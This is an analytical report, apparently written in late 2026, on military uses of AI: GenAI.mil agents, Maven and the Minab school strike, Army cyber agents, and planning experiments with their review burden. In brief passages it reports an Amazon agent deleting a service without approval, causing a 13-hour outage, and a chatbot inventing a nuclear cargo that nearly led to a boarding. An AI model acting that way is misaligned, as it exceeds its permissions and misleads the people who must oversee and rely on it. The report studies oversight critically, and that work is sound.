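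In late September, Mazol still described extending GenAI.mil's models to secret and top-secret networks as a plan. The CDAO website listed the platform as serving Level 5 "and above", but that line describes the project's purpose and gives no date. The public evidence therefore shows the office agents only on unclassified networks, although the contracts extend to classified ones.

AI may soon help decide which information belongs on which network. In October the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). An error could put a secret file within reach of thousands of office agents or hide a file from a planner who needs it.

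### Reports to Congress and work in units

Officials' favourite example is the report to Congress. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said that AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200. He was speaking as an imagined employee, so this was probably a rough illustration rather than a measurement, and he did not say whether the five hours included checking.

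Jacob Glassman, another senior official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that he had told a short-staffed team to write its report with GenAI.mil. About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and the team was judging its own work.

Glassman said that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for such gains, and compared them with the switch from typewriters to word processors. He is right that many small savings are hard to add up, but a single report is easy to measure. An office could record the hours spent writing and checking it, and ask a specialist who doesn't know how it was written to count the errors. Accuracy matters because Congress uses these reports to supervise the department.

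The CDAO has also sent technical experts into operational units. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, says the team is streamlining work at the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, the headquarters above it, but gives no error rate or comparison with earlier methods. The choice of units is more important, because both plan and command operations, so their paperwork is closer to a commander's decision than an expense claim in Washington is.

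Users' accounts are mixed. Most of the people DefenseScoop interviewed in December 2025 asked for anonymity. An infantry corporal who had used AI to write standing procedures for his company said it covered points he had not considered. A senior Army official thought Gemini might be the best model the military had given its staff. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got usable drafts that lacked military terminology and contained some generic filler. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until someone explained which tasks it was for. One official said people were "furious" that the platform could do less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot it was replacing.

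These interviews date from the first fortnight, and the platform has changed since then. Lack of training was a common complaint. The Pentagon offers free courses, and Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was a waiting list. That was about 3% of the users he claimed at the time, although Google also runs sessions and some people will have learned from colleagues.

There has been little outside assessment of GenAI.mil. Rogelberg concluded in June that the quality of the work remained unproven. She also cites a March report by the Government Accountability Office, in which many experts from government and industry warned that AI could generate false information, by accident or on purpose. That report covers the whole government and did not measure GenAI.mil. The usage figures show that staff adopted the platform quickly and that many continue to use it, but they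 do not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, takes a more gradual approach. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for a few specialist jobs such as data engineer. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the task force had "mapped out" agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that hunts for intruders on military networks.

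Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the task force trains the agents and has them operate in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. Over time it lets them work on the Army's real network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on with it to the next task. Each agent has a narrow role, and the command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails" as the agents learn.

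This is one of the clearest public examples of a military deliberately loosening supervision. It is also more cautious than letting three million people build and share agents at once. The case for speed is stronger here than in office work because an attacker using AI may move through a network faster than people can respond. The Army is buying more such agents through a separate effort, Project Griffin, for which it narrowed more than 100 proposals to two companies.

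Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but it covers a few months of narrow work and depends on the command's ability to notice when an agent strays. He did not say how many tasks the agents had done, how many corrections they had needed, or what standard an agent must meet before it gets more freedom.

Breaking Defense recounts a civilian case in which an Amazon agent reportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting again. It did so without seeking approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours. A network outage of that length at a military headquarters would cut off shared maps, messages and reports from its units, even if no agent had taken part in planning.

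### How an office error reaches a commander

Office agents can affect command less visibly, through the figures they produce. According to the official who spoke to Breaking Defense, one of the most popular uses of agents on GenAI.mil is drafting staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. The following case is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

1. A maintenance clerk in a brigade builds an agent that reads the weekly vehicle records and drafts a readiness summary. The brigade has 60 supply trucks. Of these, 42 are ready, nine are in the workshop and nine are parked outside, waiting for parts. The records mark the parked trucks with a local code, and the agent counts them as ready.
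2. The clerk sees that the summary lists 51 ready trucks and nine under repair. The total is correct, so the clerk sends the summary to the division.
3. A logistics officer at the division uses a second agent to draft the staff estimate. At five tonnes per truck, the agent calculates that the brigade can carry 255 tonnes in one trip. The true figure is 210.
4. The planners compare two courses of action. The faster one requires the brigade to move 240 tonnes of fuel and ammunition in a single trip. It seems feasible with 15 tonnes to spare, but is really 30 tonnes short.
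5. The commander chooses the faster plan. The shortage appears when the drivers report for the move, and the leading battalion must either wait for a second trip or start without some of its ammunition.

Neither agent chose the plan or gave an order, and a person approved each document. The division's officers had no obvious reason to doubt a plausible number from the brigade.

A human clerk could also misread the code, and headquarters received wrong readiness figures long before AI. But a clerk who counts the trucks by hand is more likely to know why nine of them never move. A shared agent can also repeat the same mistake in every unit that uses it, so comparing neighbouring brigades would not expose it. GenAI.mil's agents work on unclassified networks, but operational plans are often secret, so someone may copy the figure by hand to a classified network without the records that support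 it.

In June Michael played down the risks of GenAI.mil by comparing its rules with those for a web browser. He said he meant "the average employee", not warfighters in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. That distinction fails once a planner relies on the average employee's spreadsheet. Planners can best protect themselves by identifying the few figures on which the choice of plan depends and confirming them with the unit. In the example, one phone call to the brigade's motor pool could have revealed the nine parked trucks.

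## Maven and the use of AI in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an error similar to the one in the invented brigade example seems to have killed about 120 children. A US database still listed a primary school in the southern town of Minab as a military site. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, took in that entry and recommended the school as a target for that day. Nine months later, the public still cannot tell how much the software contributed to the mistake.

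### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven is a collection of programs rather than a single AI model. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists its components as computer vision, machine learning and data integration. Data integration brings together satellite images, surveillance feeds and intelligence records from separate systems so that officers can see them on one digital map.

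In computer vision, a model trained on labelled pictures searches new ones for objects such as vehicles and marks the likely matches for an analyst. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30%. Those figures predate the war, and the software may well have improved since. They also cover only object recognition, and finding out who uses a building usually takes other intelligence.

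A proposed target can therefore start as something new in an image or as an old entry in a database. Minab was an old entry, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The site went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Much less is known about the language model, Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites a stronger claim from the Washington Post, that Maven and Claude together sifted classified data and suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations.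 Both reports can be true if a point of interest becomes a target only when an officer accepts it, or if the suggestions came from other parts of Maven.

Claude may not have been the only language model involved. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the government told a court it had used xAI's model Grok to enable strikes on Iran. None of these accounts shows a model choosing its own searches step by step. Maven was a decision-support system in this war, but it is unclear whether it contained an agent in the sense used here.

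Under US doctrine, as The Decoder explains, commanders make the formal decision to prioritise and strike a target, and they must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Hegseth told senators in April that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. In the terms used earlier, this is approval of the final product. The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the Minab target, how many people examined it or what Maven displayed to them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) presents this as his own assessment.

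The military's case for Maven rests largely on speed and staff numbers. Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues take this comparison from a 2024 publication by Probasco. The comparison measures how much work a small team could do, not how often either group picked the wrong target. Some of the reduction in staff probably came from better networks and databases, which would have shrunk the old cell even without AI.

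In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make Maven permanent. A memo from Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, establishes it as a "program of record", which would give it a regular place in the defence budget and, Feinberg wrote, "stable funding and resourcing". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used the system. The article appeared on 21 March, three weeks after the strike on the school, while the inquiry into the strike was still under way.

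### Thirteen thousand targets in a month

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

Any figure for how long officers spent checking each target is a guess, because the Pentagon has published neither the number of reviewers nor the dates on which they worked. Spread evenly over a day, 1,000 strikes come to one every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare a target list for months before a war, and many people can review it at once. Twenty officers working around the clock for one day could give each of 1,000 targets nearly half an hour. There is some evidence of haste, however. Bloomberg's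 sources said that work on target lists that once took hours took minutes, and that the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

Rapid targeting did not end the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Commanders can use targeting software to find another thousand sites without having worked out whether hitting them would end the war.

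### The strike on the school

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

Torpey recounts the site's history, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and logged comments about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the people who built the strike package never received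 the comments.

Press accounts differ on what happened inside the headquarters. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said instead that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records. It is unclear why they expected this.

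CNN's sources imply that people overrode a safeguard that worked, while Bloomberg's imply that people relied on one that may never have existed. These accounts could both be true if the warnings were in another program, or if reminders about old files were so common that staff had stopped reading them. Both outlets' sources are anonymous, and later articles, including O'Connor's and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), give much the same causes but add little independent confirmation.

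A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software caused the error, and that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with the contracts partly supported the point about data, saying that the government keeps primary responsibility for its quality. After the strike, however, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised to provide it in February.

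In June The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty is plausible, because a supplier would not normally see what officers ask a model on a classified network. So although Anthropic is the company best placed to explain Claude's behaviour, it may not have the information to do so.

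In March, less than two weeks after the strike, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. Accounts from September give more weight to reliance on AI, although trusting software too much is also a human mistake.

### Official findings

The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November. Its preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault, according to press reports in March, and senior officials then passed the case to a general outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Lawmakers publicly called for the findings to be released in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release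 findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

In its September report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. A criminal conviction would require stronger proof. The passages that Torpey quotes concern the duty to check the target and do not establish whether a person or a program introduced the error.

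### Four explanations and the records that would test them

**Stale data** is the best-supported explanation, because every detailed account includes it. An inquiry could confirm it from the database entry's edit history, the date someone last verified the entry, and the dates of the attached images. But stale data explains only how the school got onto the list. The school had looked like one from above for at least eight years, so an inquiry must also explain why nobody noticed.

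Tempo may partly explain the strike on the school. To test this, investigators need to know when the site was added to the target list and when each reviewer opened and approved the file. If it was added months before the war, the rush of the first day is a weak explanation, because people had time to check and did not use it. If it was added in the last few days, time pressure matters much more. Investigators could also compare approval times from quieter weeks. If reviewers spent two minutes on a file even then, they were following a habit, and a slower war would not have prevented the strike.

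**Weak human review** covers both the ignored warnings and the misplaced trust in Maven. A log of warnings, with the name of whoever dismissed each one, would help investigators decide between the CNN and Bloomberg accounts. They would also need a list of the sources each reviewer opened and a copy of what was on the screen at approval. An approver who saw a playground would have made a much worse mistake than one who saw only "Revolutionary Guard facility" and a set of coordinates, and so had little to question. Training material would show whether anyone had told users that Maven did not check the age of records.

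Staff cuts may also have weakened the review. According to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist from any such team examined the site before the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and said militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm.

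**Model error** has the least public evidence behind it. The image-recognition software could have misread a photograph, the ranking software could have given the site too high a priority, or a language model could have written a misleading summary. Testing these possibilities requires the version of each model, the data and instructions it received, and its saved output. Running a language model again may not reproduce the original output, because it can give different answers to the same question. Rerunning it may also be impractical, since President Trump announced the day before the strike that Claude would be removed from federal systems.

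Language models can mislead analysts in wartime. Torpey describes a separate episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East. US forces nearly boarded the ship. No public evidence suggests that a language model invented information in this way at Minab, where the false information was already in the database.

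If Maven passed on the database entry unchanged, whether that counts as a software error depends on what the Pentagon had asked the software to do, so the contract and its technical requirements would matter as much as the logs. Investigators could also run Palantir's new checking feature on the February target list, using only information available at the time. If it flagged the school, they would know that a fairly small change could have prevented the strike. They could also count the other sites it flagged to judge whether officers could have followed up every warning.

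The USS *Vincennes*'s downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people, shows why such records matter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. That judgment requires knowing both what the system displayed and what the crew concluded. The public does not know either in enough detail for the Minab strike. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but people who approved many targets in a day may not remember what they saw for one of them. If the system did not save its screens and intermediate results, investigators cannot recover them now.

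### Why Minab cannot give an error rate

The school strike is a single disputed case, and nobody has established that a language model had any part in it. It can't be used to estimate how often Maven proposes a wrong target. Counting the school as the only error among 13,000 targets would give a tiny error rate, but it would assume that the other 12,999 were correct. A strike on a dead Iranian soldier's empty house, wrongly listed as a command post, would go unreported.

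An audit could give a better estimate of the error rate by choosing targets at random from the whole list and checking each against later evidence. Even if 200 randomly chosen targets contained no errors, a true error rate of up to about 1.5% would still be plausible, or nearly 200 of the 13,000 targets. To learn whether AI had raised or lowered the error rate, the auditors would also need the rate for similar targets that people had picked without it.

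## Experiments with officers and planning staffs

An experiment can supply the comparison missing from the Minab case, because its organisers can give the same problem to people with and without the software. The US military has used such trials mainly to measure how much faster staffs plan with AI. Academic researchers have looked more at how often people accept a machine's bad advice. Few published trials measure both, although a headquarters that adopts planning agents needs to know both.

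### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

Thunderforge is the Defense Innovation Unit's programme for bringing AI agents into war planning. When the unit announced it in March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the system would automate many traditional staff processes, help draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action. Its first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to MeriTalk, Scale AI supplies both the agents and expertise in testing them. This makes testing by someone other than Scale AI more important.

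beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents that criticise a war plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different part of the military, and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed. The finished system would also search internal databases and run the Pentagon's own combat simulations.

Scale AI expects the biggest early gain to come from those simulations. The company writes in *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) that a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years, and that wargaming is often the first step staffs drop in a crisis, because specialists need days or weeks to run a wargame. An agent that sets up and reruns a simulation from a plain-language request would let ordinary planners test options they now have to guess about. Harrell also saw plans go forward without a wargame, so this would help with a real weakness, but the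 need for such software doesn't show that it works.

Indo-Pacific Command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) had reported that the command would use the software in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, so this was probably the same exercise. Planners can learn what a tool can do from such an exercise, but to learn whether they plan better with it, the command would also need a similar staff working on the same problem without it.

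Scale AI claims in its marketing that such a comparison exists. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October item in which a "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The item also promotes a new Scale AI eBook. The same figure appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page offering the eBook for download.

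Control groups and a quality score would make this a better test than most in the field. But neither page names the organisation that ran it, and the test does not appear to be public, so for now the figure is best treated as Scale AI's own claim. Scale AI's July paper on NATO does not mention it and leaves "operational evidence" to later papers.

The sponsored page also overstates the result. The reported gain was in mission analysis, an early step in planning, but the page advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". Suppose a staff spends 30 hours on a plan, ten of them on mission analysis. Cutting those ten hours by 36% saves 3.6 hours, or 12% of the total. Even that saving depends on whether the testers counted the time officers spent checking what the agents had written.

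Scale AI's own staff are more careful in *Agentic Warfare* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), writing that the Pentagon still has to learn where AI adds value in planning.

The US Army's Command and General Staff College ran a smaller trial of mission analysis, in which a traditional human staff competed against one with AI agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform. Small Wars Journal reports significant successes in efficiency and written products, but also a clear need for human oversight. Because the trial had only one staff on each side, it is hard to tell whether the results reflect the AI agents or differences between the teams.

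The college also tested whether AI "personas" could stand in for specialists the staff lacked. This use is attractive because few staffs have an expert in every field, but it is also where review will be weakest. If a staff has no engineer, nobody on it is well placed to notice that an AI engineer persona has overestimated how much weight a bridge can carry.

Some of the case for planning software rests on analysis of how staffs work, without a trial. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle in which US forces plan daily air sorties. It argues that decision-support software could make both faster with fewer people while maintaining quality and human judgement. These are sensible cases to choose because both involve a lot of routine calculation, but a trial would need to measure whether quality holds up.

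### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has released more detailed results from its DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, companies work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and build software for one part of the managers' job. The first round took place in April 2025. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes it as a two-week event at which participants had to produce working software. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster in that round without adding mistakes.

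The two later rounds produced the figures that officials and reporters usually quote.

| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (autumn 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | Plan operations across air, sea, space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum |
| Software's time | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| People's time | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
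| Software's plans judged workable | "On par" with people overall; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
| People's plans judged workable | No percentage given | 48% |

In DASH 2, six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews work without help and then wrote software to choose a weapon for each target. At the end, crews without the software competed against crews using it. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software matched human accuracy after two weeks of development.

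Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, was less positive a few days later. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. He expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and said the two-week schedule had left no time to build in safeguards.

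The two accounts are compatible if the human crews also produced many bad plans. But even if the software is as accurate as the crews, its plans can take more work to check because it produces so many more. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, the rate Henley gives for one case, a commander would have about 90 bad solutions among 210 good ones for each problem. Henley says one change to the algorithm would have raised validity above 90%, which would still leave up to 30 bad ones.

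Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software wrote each plan about 400 times faster than the crew. It also noted that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. The 400-fold figure compares only writing times. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the software's ten plans, checking would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew spent writing its three plans.

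The machines performed much better in the third round. Seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as protecting a drifting navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the 97% and 48% figures and quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that his team saw no hallucinations.

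The 97% figure is for the best tool. The Air Force has not given an average for all seven teams, so the other tools might be much worse. The published accounts also leave out how many plans each percentage is based on and whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

The human score of 48% is a poor estimate of what an experienced staff would achieve on familiar work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people "outside of their comfort zone" (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Most were trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers pressed them to hurry. They also worked with unclassified approximations of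 their usual data.

The software was given the same briefing, and its ability to retain all of it is an advantage that would carry over to a war. But the company behind the best tool had first cleaned the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a headquarters, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance changed, and the time of under a minute does not appear to include it.

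The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully include weather, and the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. The general's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 was one that failed to allow for cloud, so the 97% in DASH 3 doesn't establish that the developers have fixed that fault.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Breaking Defense notes that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The best-supported use for such tools at present is probably to produce quick drafts that someone who knows the subject then finishes.

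The Air Force has also not said how many of these tools used language models, or whether any chose its own steps as an agent does. DASH provides good evidence that software can propose workable plans within a tightly defined task, but much less evidence about an agent that chooses which databases to search. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that early results in the services had in some cases fallen short of the hype.

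### The West Point study

DASH mainly measured the plans, while Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment on how cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, respond to advice that may be wrong. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

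The public group came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults and published in 2024. They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. For the new comparison, the researchers kept only participants aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the real rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer.

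The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

Cadets changed their answers much less often than the public, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar relative gap.) The researchers measured automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine, using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public.

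Those totals include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate the danger of a wrong recommendation. A further analysis covered only wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' odds of making the error were about 61% lower.

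This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but say that their study cannot settle the cause. In the adjusted analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted the error. The public took the survey in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing between two answers would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

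The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to them. The public barely responded to either distinction.

Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in service it would be a sensible habit. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description gave cadets no indication of whether the advice was right, and they were trusting only an assurance. Official promises of "rigorous testing", such as the Pentagon's when it launched Agent Network, may therefore make officers more willing to follow a system whether or not the tests went well.

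The study's result on algorithm aversion, or unwarranted rejection of the machine's advice, is harder to use because the reported rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are probably much too high. The calculation seems to include everyone who received AI advice, even those whose first answer already agreed with it. Someone who was right, received matching advice and kept their answer would then count as averse. The evidence is in the totals. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, for 1,180 trials, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of them, or 519, which is almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore unreliable.

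### From cadets to commanders

Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course grade. Volunteers may be more conscientious than their classmates, or more interested in AI. However, the course was compulsory, so the invitation reached cadets from every field of study.

Cadets are a reasonable stand-in for new lieutenants and a weaker one for the majors and colonels who run planning staffs. An experienced officer knows more and should notice more, but may notice less after twelve hours on duty and dozens of recommendations from a system that has been right all week. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, and no lives depended on their answers. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, older officers and other services.

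The biggest difference is the task. A cadet made one choice between two answers and had a picture and a guide to check against. An officer who reviews an agent's plan sees the end of a long trajectory and may not be shown any of the evidence behind it. In the river-crossing example, the officer would need to suspect that a report about mines was out of date without knowing that the agent had relied on it.

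The harder rounds of the experiment came closer to this, because the researchers hid one feature completely and participants could not confirm whether the advice was right. The researchers therefore left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias. This was fair for a study of whether people ignore evidence they can see, but it means the 8.3% applies only to errors a reviewer can check. The rate could be far higher for errors buried in an agent's earlier steps.

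The experiment also covered only bad advice that participants received, so it could not measure omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Staff would make such an error if they ignored a convoy because a scanning agent had wrongly dismissed it as routine. Scale AI's paper on NATO calls a related danger "wrong influence", where an agent's recommendations shorten deliberation or draw attention away from something that matters.

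### Reliable software and the arithmetic of review

A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This is plausible, because someone who has checked a hundred correct entries in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully.

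People also reject good advice from machines, so telling officers to distrust them does not solve the problem. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* dismissed their combat system's correct reading. In a less serious case, described by The War Zone, a pilot in a test by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would put him in danger. Reviewers have to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which takes knowledge and time.

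All the numbers in this illustrative example are invented. An officer on an eight-hour shift reviews 240 recommendations from an agent, with two minutes for each. The agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the officer catches 75% of the errors. On the next shift, the agent produces twice as many recommendations, and the officer, with less time for each, catches only half of the errors.

| | First shift | Second shift |
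|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 240 | 480 |
| Time for each | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 24 |
| Errors caught | 9 | 12 |
| Errors that pass | 3 | 12 |

The workload doubles and the number of errors that pass rises fourfold, although the agent is as accurate as before. To bring that number back to three at the faster pace, its developers would have to cut the error rate from 5% to 1.25%. A second reviewer would restore the two minutes and, at 75% detection, let six errors pass, but would use up some of the staff savings that justified buying the software.

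The example assumes that the officer never rejects a sound recommendation. If the officer wrongly rejected 5% of the 228 sound ones on the first shift, he or she would discard about 11, more than the number of errors caught.

The effect that Lyell and Coiera describe can also cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose the developers reduce its error rate from 5% to 2%, but the officer comes to trust it and catches only 35% of its errors instead of 75%. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and pass review then rises slightly, from 1.25% to 1.3%.

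Nobody has published detection rates for officers reviewing a military agent's work, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. Officers might catch nearly all the mistakes in a field they know and almost none outside it. The West Point study does not provide these rates because it measured how often people moved to a wrong answer, while a reviewer mostly has to find mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

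### Having both speed and careful checking

A headquarters that drafts plans with software can probably spend part of the time saved on checking them carefully and still finish sooner. In DASH 2, a crew needed 16 minutes to write three plans. With software that drafts in eight seconds, the crew could spend three minutes checking each plan and still finish in under ten. If it used the full 16 minutes, it could check each plan for more than five, which might produce a better decision.

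That time for review is hard to protect once the software exists. A commander who can have ten plans will be tempted to ask for ten, or for three plans against each of four times as many targets. Bloomberg's sources described that loss of checking time in the war with Iran, and Hegseth's funding rules may give commands no credit for a careful rejection. Kahn and colleagues argue that even a well-trained officer will pass on an algorithm's errors if standing orders require staff to trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

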